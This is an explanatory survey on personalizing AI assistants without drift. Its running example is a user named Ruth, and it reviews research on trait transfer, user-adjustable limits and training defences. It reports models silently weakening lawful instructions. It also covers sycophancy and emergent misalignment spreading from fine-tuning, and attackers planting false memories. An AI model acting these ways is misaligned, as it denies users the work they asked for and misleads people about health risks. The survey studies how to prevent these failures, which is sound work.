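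The signal can also be hard to filter out. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. Deleting every "thou" and band name from Ruth's conversations might therefore leave some of her assistant's traits in the data.

Students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can learn a behaviour together with the arbitrary condition that triggers it.

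This matters for personal assistants because adapters for the same product usually modify the same original model. If the developer trains that model on answers from Ruth's version, the teacher and student have the same origin, which is when the effect is strongest. But the effect should be weaker in a real training set, because her answers would be a tiny part of it. It should also be weaker if the developer pretrains the next assistant from scratch.

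### Measuring what everyone else gets

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that trains a shared language model with user codes on a strongly atypical group and then measures how the group changes ordinary users' answers. *SharedRep-RLHF* tested minorities as small as 1% of the data but measured how well the method served the minority. Williams and colleagues' 20% figure comes closer, but their atypical group rewarded harmful behaviour, which is different from having an unusual taste in music.

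A robotics study has a more suitable design. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulated several users correcting one delivery robot as it learned, then reran the simulation with the same random numbers but without one user's corrections. The other users made about as many corrections in both runs. But the mix of reasons for correcting the robot, such as moving too fast or leaving an object behind, differed by 5.5 percentage points more than it did between reruns with new random seeds.

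A developer could run a similar test on an assistant by training one version with 1% of users like Ruth and another with ordinary users in their place, keeping everything else the same. The developer would then compare the two versions' answers to ordinary users, and to new users without a code, on music and on unrelated subjects such as medicine. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the answers vary by chance. A third version, in which the 1% shared a popular taste that was equally hard to learn, would help show whether unpopularity made any difference.

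The comparison would need to cover the assistant's character as well as its style. The leak would be easy to spot if other users' album reviews contained "thou". But if the assistant wrote to those users in modern prose and was slightly more likely to agree when they asked about skipping their medication, a developer who had checked only for archaic English would wrongly conclude that Ruth's code was working.

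## What should a user be able to change, and how can a system enforce the limit?

A developer that keeps Ruth's taste out of everyone else's answers still has to decide how much of her own assistant she may change. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three layers of limits, in which a lower layer can't override a higher one. The top layer is the law, which rules out things like incitement to genocide. Companies then set their own limits on legal but contested content, so one might permit a far-left or far-right assistant and another only a centrist one. Users decide the rest, including the style and reading level of the answers.

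Their article is a policy argument and reports no experiments. It lists benefits of personalization, such as better service for people whose dialects current models handle badly, and risks, such as dependency and the reinforcement of existing biases. It doesn't rank them by likelihood or severity. One risk is that the people whom the defaults serve worst have to do the most work to correct them. Ruth would have to make many choices to get a style that most users get automatically.

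Ruth's "thou" clearly belongs in the third layer, but advice about her blood-pressure tablets is harder to place. Kirk and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's principle that society should restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Skipping the tablets would mainly harm Ruth, so on that principle she could choose an assistant that tells her it's fine. One reply is that her freedom to skip the tablets doesn't make skipping them safe, and she can't choose freely if her assistant misleads her about the risk.

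### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, last revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override, and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb, but a user who asks the model to roast them can generally override the default against abuse.

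Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, users can change two kinds of default. They must override "user-level" rules explicitly but can override "guidelines" implicitly, for example through their history (OpenAI, 2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version with the previous one and found that this distinction remains. The October 2025 version also ruled out personalization that overrides anything above a guideline, and Mowshowitz reports no change to principles of that kind.

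These rules cover how a model treats instructions, not how a developer trains it, but applying the same distinction to personalized reward models would limit them a lot. Ruth's picks are implicit evidence, so a reward model trained on them could make the assistant blunter or more archaic, but it couldn't switch off a user-level rule. She would have to ask for that in words. This seems sensible, because someone who picks a flattering draft may have liked its jokes rather than the flattery.

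In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). But the model isn't supposed to tell people what it thinks they want to hear, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Those two aims can conflict. Dataconomy reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT users could now adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji. Models that researchers trained to be warm made more factual errors and agreed more with users' mistakes. A setting that only changes the prompt may have a weaker effect. Still, a company can't stop users from changing a model's accuracy just by leaving it out of the settings menu, because style settings such as warmth may affect it too.

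Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, also combines a few absolute limits with adjustable defaults. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and the businesses that build on Claude can widen or narrow what users may change. Claude is supposed to be more careful about requests to loosen its behaviour than about requests to tighten it. It may take on a different voice, as an actor does, but its values should stay the same, which is similar to the distinction between a style and a persona. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules for how to act.

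Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but models don't always comply, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. If the same thing happened with Ruth's reviews, she might ask for unqualified praise of an album and get an unrequested paragraph of criticism. The study didn't test tastes, but it shows that an assistant can fail by refusing to adapt as well as by adapting too much.

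### Do fixed limits repeat the majority's rule?

Someone with a minority taste might object that these limits bring back the original problem. Personal reward models exist because a shared standard didn't account for people like Ruth, and now a shared standard limits how far her model can adapt to her taste.

The standard may not even be the majority's. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same argument, describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project it cites, five contractors supplied half of the feedback, and in another, about 20 people supplied 80%. On this view, supposedly general models are already personalized to a few paid raters and the people who wrote the raters' instructions.

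There are several replies:

- **Limits can cover harm and leave taste alone.** A rule against dangerous medical advice doesn't require anyone to like modern prose. But someone has to judge what is harmful, and judges can confuse harm with unfamiliar manners. In the profanity experiment, for instance, an automated judge gave very low scores to answers that were merely rude.
- **Companies can set different limits.** A person who finds one assistant too restrictive can look for another. This helps only if there is another good one, and it again leaves the extra work to the minority.
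- **Limits also protect minorities.** Kirk and colleagues' examples of misuse include an assistant that someone has adapted to write misogynistic comments. Without limits, the people it targets would pay for its owner's freedom.
- **Some limits come from law.** Courts and voters can challenge a law more easily than a company's policy, although majorities make laws too.

The objection is strong when a limit concerns style or opinion. It is much weaker when the limit concerns whether missing a dose is dangerous, because the answer doesn't depend on how many people share Ruth's taste. A developer therefore has good reason to separate the two kinds of judgement when building the reward.

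### Putting the limit into the reward

The simplest way to combine a shared standard with a personal one is to add their scores:

total score = shared score + w × user score,

where w is the weight on the user's taste. Suppose Ruth asks whether she can skip her tablets, and the assistant drafts three answers. Her reward model has learned that she likes archaic prose and also that she likes agreement. The scores here are invented.

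| Answer | Shared score | Ruth's score | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politely advises her to keep taking them | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Bluntly tells her, in archaic English, to keep taking them | 1.8 | 1.5 | **3.3** | 4.8 |
| Assures her, in archaic English, that skipping them is fine | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | **7.0** |

At a weight of 1, the second answer wins. It is sound advice in her style, which is what personalization should produce. At a weight of 2, the harmful third answer wins. It overtakes the second at a weight of 1.12, where their totals are equal. At weights below 0.2, the first answer wins and she gets no personalization.

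No weight works for every question, because in a weighted sum a high enough score for taste can always make up for a low score for safety. If her reward model had scored the third answer at 10, for example, that answer would have won at any weight above about 0.33.

A constraint prevents that trade. If the system first rejects every answer with a shared score below 1, only the first two answers remain, and the second wins at either weight and would still win at a weight of 100. Ruth can then give her taste as much weight as she likes, but only among acceptable answers.

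Deciding what a score of 1 means is harder. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, a reward model could score every answer to one question 10 points higher, and all of them would pass the floor. So the developer needs to set a fixed scale, for example by training a separate model on answers that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

A separate model also addresses the objection about minorities. If the shared score measures what most people prefer, an excellent archaic album review might score only 0.4, and the floor would reject it for being archaic. A model trained to judge only whether an answer is dangerous or false shouldn't reject the review for its style, as long as the training labels don't penalize unusual language. Ruth's choices should never be used to train this model, because tuning a reward model on one person's preferences can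 make it worse at judging safety.

Some training methods apply the floor to the average score instead of to each answer. They maximize

average of user score + λ × (shared score − 1),

and raise λ whenever the average shared score falls below 1. This is a weighted sum that adjusts its own weights, so it works better than guessing w. But good answers can still make up for bad ones. If sound answers score 2 and harmful ones −1, the assistant could give harmful answers a third of the time and still average exactly 1.

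The limit itself can also be a setting. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, trained a network that generates an adapter from a list of safety policies on subjects such as privacy and misinformation. An operator can switch each policy on or off for a particular user. In a test on harmful prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model answered safely 80.0% of the time without the adapter and 97.6% with every policy on. In a version with simpler training, the model answered safely 90.9% of the time with the relevant policy off.

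Different users may need different policies, for example because of their age or country. But with this design, anyone who can change the list of policies can also remove a limit. A company that wants a limit to apply to everyone should enforce it where personal settings can't override it.

### Why screening answers doesn't prevent drift

If the assistant's weights never change, requiring each answer to meet a minimum standard achieves most of what a developer wants. This requirement is less effective once the developer has trained the assistant on Ruth's scores, even if every answer used in training met that standard.

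The screen checks answers one at a time, so it can miss what the assistant learns from many answers together. A few hundred admiring album reviews can teach the assistant to approve of whatever Ruth shows it, even if each review is harmless. In the experiments on trait spillover, training on harmless-looking examples of cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests. A filter for harmful answers would probably not have removed those examples.

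Like the KL penalty, the screen covers only the prompts used in training, so if those are all about records, it never checks an answer about tablets.

The developer could keep screening answers after training, so that the system checks the answer about tablets before Ruth reads it. This would catch the worst answers but not a general decline. Suppose the shared score of the assistant's medical answers has fallen from about 2.0 to about 1.2 because it plays down risks without quite denying them. Every answer still passes a floor of 1, even though the assistant has changed in the way the developer wanted to avoid.

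### Where the system keeps the taste

Much therefore depends on whether Ruth's taste changes any weights. The table compares four places to store it.

| Where the taste is | Can she read and edit it? | What it can change in the assistant | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text profile | Yes | The prompt | Delete the text |
| A personal score for ranking drafts | Only if the score uses readable features | Which draft she gets | Use the shared score |
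| A small user code | Not directly | Behaviour, within a range that shared weights determine | Reset the code |
| A full adapter | No | Any layer that the adapter modifies | Unload the adapter |

A text profile is the easiest for Ruth to check. If it includes the line "likes to be agreed with", she can delete it. But a profile can still make an assistant more flattering or more compliant, as the tests of memory systems showed. Luo and colleagues also warn that attackers can use conversations that seem harmless to plant false entries in an assistant's long-term memory, where they stay until a related question brings them up.

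Unlike the other methods, ranking guarantees a limit on how much more likely a given kind of answer can become. Choosing among N drafts can make it at most N times as likely, because it has to appear in one of the drafts first. If the original assistant wrongly approves of skipping tablets once in 1,000 answers, the best of 16 drafts will do so at most 16 times in 1,000, however bad Ruth's reward model is. With a floor on each draft, the rate should be lower still. Training has no such limit, and in the earlier example with a β of 0.2, a two-point gap multiplied an answer's relative odds by about 22,000.

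The same ceiling prevents ranking from producing a style that the assistant rarely uses. A profile can help, because an assistant whose prompt includes "write in seventeenth-century English" will put "thou" in most of its drafts. The system can then use Ruth's score to choose the draft with the right bluntness and generosity. The ceiling then applies to the assistant with the profile in its prompt, so the developer should check how that version answers medical questions. For a taste like Ruth's, which a sentence or two can mostly describe, combining a profile with ranking seems a better first choice than an adapter, though it takes more computation per answer because the assistant has to write several drafts.

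For tastes that are hard to put into words, a developer may need to store something learned in training, but this can be much smaller than a full adapter.

### How much of a personal adapter is personal?

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (October 2026) examines how much adapters trained separately for each user have in common. The adapters came from an existing method, and each one has 4.19 million parameters and modifies 64 matrices in Llama-2-7B.

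For each matrix, they took the changes made by one group of users' adapters and found the 32 output directions that accounted for the most change. They then measured how much of another user's change, D, lay along those directions:

coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²,

where the columns of Q are the 32 directions. The output has 4,096 dimensions, so 32 random directions would cover about 0.78% of the change. The directions learned from other users covered 54.1–67.9%, depending on the task.

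The researchers also trained adapters on random mixtures of different users' examples. Directions from these adapters still covered a lot of the change, though 14.3–21.0 percentage points less than directions from real users. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from training on the task itself, whoever wrote the examples, so it doesn't mean that people share more than half of their tastes. A third to almost half of each change lay outside the 32 directions. An unusual taste might fall mostly in that part, but the paper doesn't report results for atypical users separately.

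The researchers used these findings to design a system called LINEUP, which works in three steps:

1. It trains a bank of 32 small adapters, or factors, on data from many users.
2. A new user's history selects a shortlist of factors. Each request then determines which four the system uses and how strongly.
3. A code of eight numbers, c, makes a final correction. At certain layers, the system adds Vc to the model's activations, where V is a matrix that all users share. It estimates c from the user's history and then refines it with a little training.

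LINEUP trains eight numbers per user instead of 4.19 million, which cuts storage for each user from about 8.4 megabytes to 16 bytes. Adding a user doesn't change the factors or V. On six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark for personalization, LINEUP had the best average result on all 12 measures. When predicting which tag a user would give a film, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for private adapters and 47.0% for a shared model without personalization.

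The eight numbers account for little of that gain. Without the correction step, accuracy on the film task was still 63.4%. When the system chose its shortlist of factors at random instead of from the user's history, accuracy fell to 49.7%. Most of the personalization therefore comes from using the history to choose among shared parts, so the system has to keep that history, or a summary of it, as well as the code.

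All of these tests measured success at the task rather than honesty, flattery or any other trait, so we can only infer that a smaller code would cause less persona drift. The inference is reasonable because eight numbers can't encode as many accidental changes as 4.19 million can, and a developer can test them more thoroughly. If each number has a minimum and a maximum, there are only 256 combinations of extremes to try. The choice of factors adds many more possibilities, however, since there are 35,960 ways to choose four from 32.

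However, a small code limits how many ways an assistant can change, not how far it can change in each of them, and a change of character may not need many numbers. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o give misaligned answers by strengthening a single internal feature. If one of LINEUP's shared directions happened to make the model more flattering, changing one number in Ruth's code would be enough to increase the flattery.

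LINEUP's other advantage is that it can adapt to each request. The researchers measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would help with particular requests. Even for a single user, differences between requests accounted for 61–83% of the variation in this benefit. A private adapter makes the same change to the weights whether Ruth asks about an album or her tablets, while LINEUP could choose one set of factors for music and another for medicine. But the researchers trained and tested a separate version for each task, so they never checked whether a person's learned taste in films affected answers on other subjects.

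## Which training methods keep a personal model's other traits in place?

A developer who trains an adapter for Ruth has to choose its size, the layers it changes and what else goes into the training data. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested which choices of this kind affect how far a trait spreads beyond the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned five models on either unsafe or sycophantic answers. After each run, they measured how often the trait appeared on the training subject, such as medicine, and on other subjects, such as home repairs.

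To compare the two rates, they converted each to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For most pairs of subjects, the results of all the runs then fell close to one straight line:

z_out = α + β × z_in.

The line was roughly the same across models, learning rates and training lengths. Lowering the learning rate or training for less time therefore reduces the trait elsewhere mainly because the model learns less of it on the training subject. Predicting one model's results from a line fitted to the other four gave a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

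To make a trait more local without weakening it, a developer needs a smaller slope, β. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, neither changing the adapter's rank from 1 to 256 nor changing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, moved the slope by more than 0.13. A smaller adapter is therefore not necessarily more local. This is also a reason to be cautious about the eight-number codes in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, though Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test anything like them.

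The choice of layers made more difference. When a model was trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if only the first three layers could change and 0.37 if only the last three could. For example, if the intercept α is −0.8 in both cases and the model gives unsafe advice in 84% of its medical answers, the predicted rate of unsafe advice on home repairs is about 43% with the first three layers trained and 33% with the last three. The real intercepts may differ, which could widen or reverse this gap.

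Even with equal intercepts, the benefit depends on how strongly the model has learned the trait. At a medical rate of 50%, both lines predict 21%. At 16%, the line for training the last layers predicts 12%, slightly worse than the 8% predicted by the other line. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they matched runs with nearly equal rates on the training subject. Training the last layers lowered the rate elsewhere by a median of 2 percentage points overall, but by 28 points when the rate on the training subject was at least 50%.

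Whichever layers the researchers trained, the model was about as sycophantic on other subjects as on the training subject. If the same held for Ruth, an assistant that learned to flatter her in 60% of its answers about her newsletter would also flatter her in about 60% of its answers about her health. The experiment may overstate how far sycophancy spreads, because its training examples on law and medicine share a format in which users give their name and state a mistaken belief, whereas a request for an album review looks quite different from a question about tablets. But sycophancy is the trait that rewards for pleasing a user most plausibly encourage, so training only the last layers is a poor defence for a personal model.

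Training only late layers may also have a drawback. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the skill carried over less well to other kinds of text if they trained only those layers. An adapter trained that way on Ruth's album reviews might use "thou" less reliably in her emails.

### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Anthropic researchers and others introduced in 2025, uses a persona vector to take away the reason for learning a trait. The vector, v, is the same kind of difference in average activations that Liu and colleagues used for their forecasts. During fine-tuning, the system changes the activations h at a chosen layer to

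h + s × v,

where s is the strength of the steering. After training, the developer removes the vector.

Making a model more flattering during training can stop it from learning flattery. Suppose Ruth's examples show a flattery level of 4 and the original model's level is 1. Ordinary training would change the weights until the model reached 4. If the vector already adds 3, training has little reason to change the weights to add flattery, and the model returns to about 1 when the vector is removed.

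Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared this method with several others in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. They measured misalignment on general questions and checked whether the model had still learned the behaviour in the data. That behaviour, though harmful, stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach. In a separate test, they used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller model's maths, starting from 66.3% accuracy.

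The first two columns are averages over the four datasets. A good defence has a low figure in the first column and high figures in the others.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Trained behaviour on its own subject | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
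| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
| 5% ordinary data, specially selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | Not tested |

Preventative steering was the best at preventing general misalignment, but it also interfered with what the model learned from the data. On legal questions, the trained behaviour fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. Something similar could happen to Ruth if the vector for flattery partly overlaps with generosity towards albums. The vector would supply some of the generosity during training, and she would lose that part when the developer removed the vector.

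The failure in reinforcement learning is more serious for personalized reward models, because a developer who trains an assistant on Ruth's scores would be using reinforcement learning. Even with weaker steering, accuracy ended at 66.0%, so the model learned nothing useful. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning learns from answers it writes itself, and here it wrote them while steered towards an evil character. With fixed examples, the vector can't affect the answers in the data.

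Steering interferes less with learning when the data is harmless. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a model 1,000 recent facts. This made it more likely to make things up, perhaps because the model has trouble distinguishing unfamiliar facts from made-up ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to return fabrication to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the steering vector while the model answered, instead of adding it during training, reduced accuracy to 37%.

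Researchers also steered a model while training it on ordinary medical answers that didn't encourage any bad trait. The model's sycophancy and tendency to make things up fell from their original levels to about zero, and its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed. A developer could therefore steer a model during training without knowing whether a given user's data is risky.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, got weaker results in three models trained on sycophantic answers. The models were sycophantic 89–100% of the time after ordinary training, and 28%, 60% and 76% of the time with the strongest steering. The researchers steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which might explain part of the difference.

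Steering also changed behaviour it wasn't aimed at. In the largest model, steering against sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one test, though compliance didn't change on a second test and fell slightly on a third. Steering against invented facts made all three models much better at resisting harmful requests, and this seems to be mostly because it undid damage from the training data. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller changes may be noise. But a developer who checked only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed even the large ones.

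### Naming the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues tried on unpopular tastes, uses the same idea but supplies the trait through a temporary instruction in the training prompt. For Ruth, the instruction might be "You flatter the user". Training on flattering examples with that instruction puts less pressure on the assistant to become flattering when the instruction is absent.

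The method takes little compute, and it didn't interfere with reinforcement learning in Kaczér and colleagues' maths test. It removed less than half of the general misalignment in their 7-billion-parameter model, but a larger share in a 32-billion-parameter one.

One experiment is close to Ruth's taste. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used risky advice in four styles: German, Shakespearean, poetic and all capitals. It compared inoculation prompting with a new technique that puts the risky data behind a special marker. Both let the styles carry over to other contexts while suppressing the misalignment, and inoculation prompting worked better overall. A model can therefore keep "thou" without keeping a bad trait from the same answers. Ruth's case is harder in one respect, because generosity and flattery are harder to tell apart than a Shakespearean style and dangerous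 advice.

Inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait. If every training example has the inoculation prompt, the model never sees the wanted behaviour without it and may learn to produce both traits only when the prompt is there. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples, originally 5% of the data, to fill a quarter of the training. They paired them with varied ordinary prompts and used the inoculation prompt only for the other examples.

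They tried this on six pairs of traits. In one, a model had to learn to introduce itself from answers that were mostly also sycophantic. In all six cases, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Clean examples for Ruth would be blunt, archaic answers that disagree with her.

A developer needs some way of finding those examples. In these tests, labelling flattering answers as clean substantially increased the unwanted trait, but labelling clean answers as flattering did little harm. An automatic filter should therefore reject any borderline answer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that even 1% of clean data helped if they repeated it often enough.

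Some traits are hard to bring out with a prompt, for example because the model refuses. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter. The developer first trains one adapter to show only the unwanted trait, then freezes it and attaches it while training a second adapter on the real data. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

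Inoculation adapters were compared with other methods on nine pairs of traits. One test used a base model, which follows prompts unreliably, and data that taught it to write in capitals and to be sycophantic. Only the inoculation adapters reduced the sycophancy, and only partly. Over all nine pairs, the basic version of the adapters suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Versions that let the model reduce the frozen adapter's effect for particular words kept more of the wanted traits. The averages are too uncertain to show how much better any of these is.

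The inoculation adapter worked about as well when it was trained on unrelated conversations as when it was trained on the same questions as the main training, so a developer could build one flattery adapter and use it for every user. But an adapter for the wrong trait worked much less well, and a random one didn't help at all, so the developer has to know which trait to guard against.

Inoculation prompts have another weakness, which is that the unwanted trait may return when a later prompt resembles the one from training.

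### Removing a concept

Concept ablation takes the opposite approach to steering. Instead of supplying the trait, the system removes its direction from the activations during training, so the model can't use it to fit the data. For a single direction v of length 1, the activations h become

h − (v · h) × v.

This removes the part of h that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The system also does this when it calculates weight updates. If there are several directions, it removes the parts of h along all of them.

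Removing a concept also removes the part of any wanted trait that overlaps with it. Suppose the direction for generous reviews has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for flattery. Ablating flattery leaves √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of the generosity direction's length, so the model can still learn generosity from the part that remains. At a cosine of 0.95, only 0.31 would remain.

In Riché and colleagues' tests, on average, ablation was a worse compromise between the two traits than the inoculation adapters, but it did slightly better than inoculation prompting on the three traits that prompts couldn't reliably bring out. These tests paired traits such as speaking French and giving dangerous advice, which probably overlap less than Ruth's do.

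### Keeping everything else the same

Unlike the methods above, a KL penalty doesn't require a developer to name the trait, because it discourages any change from the original model. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training examples themselves, and it nearly halved how much of the trained behaviour the model learned.

The penalty's effect on unusual behaviour was uneven. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, such as a plus sign standing for multiplication. Accuracy on the swapped versions was 30–38% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0–1% with the penalty. But on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. It isn't clear which of these tasks a taste for seventeenth-century English resembles more. The original model can already write that way when asked,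 which is encouraging, but the penalty directly discourages it from doing so unasked.

A developer could instead apply the penalty only to unrelated prompts. Training could then freely change Ruth's album reviews while the penalty kept her medical answers close to the original model's. Riché and colleagues tried this, and it had the worst overall results of the methods they compared, even though they picked the best of three penalty strengths for each pair of traits.

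However, a method scored well on those tests if it let the wanted trait spread. A model trained to speak French was supposed to speak French on every subject. If Ruth wants "thou" only in her newsletter, a method that stops every trait from spreading suits her. The session-number experiment also supports using such a method, since a similar penalty under the default prompt removed most of the misaligned answers under other prompts. If she wants archaic English everywhere, the penalty would suppress a trait she wants. The developer has to find out which she prefers and can't tell from album reviews alone.

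Mixing ordinary examples into the training data is a gentler way to keep other behaviour the same. The examples show the model how to behave on other subjects without restricting what it learns from Ruth. Kaczér and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters. They scored each candidate by comparing how surprising it was to an aligned model and to several deliberately misaligned ones:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε),

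where the loss is the average of −log probability for each token, and the small number ε prevents very predictable answers from dominating. If the losses are 2.0 and 1.0, the score is about 1. If they are 1.1 and 1.0, it is only about 0.1. A high score means that a misaligned character would be unlikely to write the answer, so training on it should push the model away from that character.

The highest-scoring answers were often refusals, which made the model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers filtered them out. With 5% of this selected data, the model learned as much from the main dataset as it did with no defence. The researchers scored answers using misaligned models from other subjects, so the method doesn't depend on having seen the new data. Its main drawback was that about 13% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 18% with no defence and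 4% with preventative steering.

Ordinary examples could do more for Ruth if they included a combination missing from her own choices, such as an answer that praises an album warmly and then corrects a mistake in her article. Such answers would show the assistant that admiration doesn't require agreement. The experiment with warm but calming replies to confrontational users suggests that this can work, though its scoring made the size of the benefit uncertain.

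### Changing the training objective

SFT and DPO can cause different amounts of drift even on the same subject. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six training objectives on harmless tasks in maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They measured drift by how often the model chose the answer that fit the trait on questions about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

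SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting caused clear drift, but only after training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. SFT caused the most. Neither SFT with a KL penalty nor odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) caused measurable drift at any training length. Scores on tests of sycophancy, truthfulness and toxicity stayed fairly stable with most of the objectives, so the drift was specific rather than a general decline.

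ORPO combines imitation with a preference. The study writes its loss as

SFT loss on the chosen answer − λ × log sigmoid(log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)),

where p is the model's probability for an answer and λ sets the weight of the preference. DPO can succeed by making the rejected answer much less likely while the chosen one hardly changes, which leaves the model free to move towards answers that nobody has rated. The SFT term keeps pulling ORPO towards the chosen answers. The researchers offer a similar explanation but haven't tested it.

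The model learned more slowly with ORPO than with inoculation prompting. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, it solved 60.0% of problems with ORPO, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting. ORPO also did worse when there was little training data, which is the usual situation with one user.

This result may also not apply to Ruth because the rejected answers in the experiment included unsafe ones, which showed ORPO directly what to avoid. Ruth's rejected answers would often be polite, sensible and modern. DPO drifted despite training on similar examples, so the unsafe answers can't fully explain ORPO's result, but ORPO might do less well without them.

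Inoculation prompting may have failed to prevent drift here because the added instructions called for faults such as reward hacking and bad logic, not narcissism. An instruction that names one trait may not prevent drift in another.

If each comparison contains two answers of 300 tokens, Ruth's 20 choices come to 12,000 tokens, and training would need about 33 passes through them to reach 400,000. Reinforcement learning reaches that total sooner because the assistant keeps writing new answers. Sixteen drafts for each of 83 prompts would be enough. A developer can therefore lower the risk by training briefly. But these thresholds come from maths and similar tasks, and 200 scatological answers were enough to cause some harmful behaviour in another model.

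### Correcting the adapter afterwards

A developer with thousands of adapters may not want to retrain them. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calculation that edits a finished adapter instead. The method compares the original model's weights before and after its assistant training to find the directions that training changed most. It then splits the adapter's change into parts according to whether they use those directions for their input, their output, both or neither.

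It keeps the part that uses both exactly as it is. It multiplies each other part by

1 / (1 + E / (E_both + 0.05 × E_total)),

where E is the part's squared size, E_both is the squared size of the part it keeps, and E_total is the squared size of the whole change. For example, if the kept part has 10% of the total and the part that uses neither has 70%, the method shrinks the latter to 18% of its original strength.

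Training adapters on 19,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 unsafe answers raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success at following instructions from 74% to 83%, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 3% to 61%. The correction reduced compliance to 2% and left success at 79%. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, it cut compliance from 49% to 1% with no loss of success. One older correction method worked well in Gemma but not at all in Llama. Another made both models safe but worse at following instructions than before the adapters were trained.

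These results concern refusals, which the researchers detected by looking for stock phrases. The correction is much less certain to limit flattery. The method assumes that changes along the directions of assistant training are safe, whichever way the adapter moves along them. It would therefore leave unchanged an adapter that exactly reversed assistant training. This matters because training on many different traits has tended to move models back towards their state before assistant training. Assistant training also shapes how agreeable a model is, so the method could keep an increase in flattery.

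An unusual style may have the opposite problem. If assistant training involved little archaic English, Ruth's "thou" could lie mostly in the parts that the method shrinks.

### Using the methods for many users

A service can't choose a separate defence for every user by hand, because it has few examples from each person, no staff to review them, and no list of users' tastes. But the traits it needs to protect are mostly the same for everyone. A developer can know that the assistant shouldn't become more flattering or reckless without predicting that someone will want nu metal reviews in archaic English. The table shows what each method needs and what data researchers have tested it on.

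| Method | What the developer has to supply | Training data in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training only late layers | A choice of layers | Unsafe and sycophantic advice, reading comprehension |
| Preventative steering | A vector for each protected trait | Harmful, sycophantic and invented answers, new facts, ordinary medical answers |
| Inoculation | A prompt or adapter for each protected trait | Harmful advice, mixtures of wanted and unwanted traits, harmless tasks |
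| Concept ablation | Directions for each protected trait | Mixtures of wanted and unwanted traits |
| KL penalty | A strength, and unrelated prompts in one version | Harmful advice, mixtures of traits, harmless tasks |
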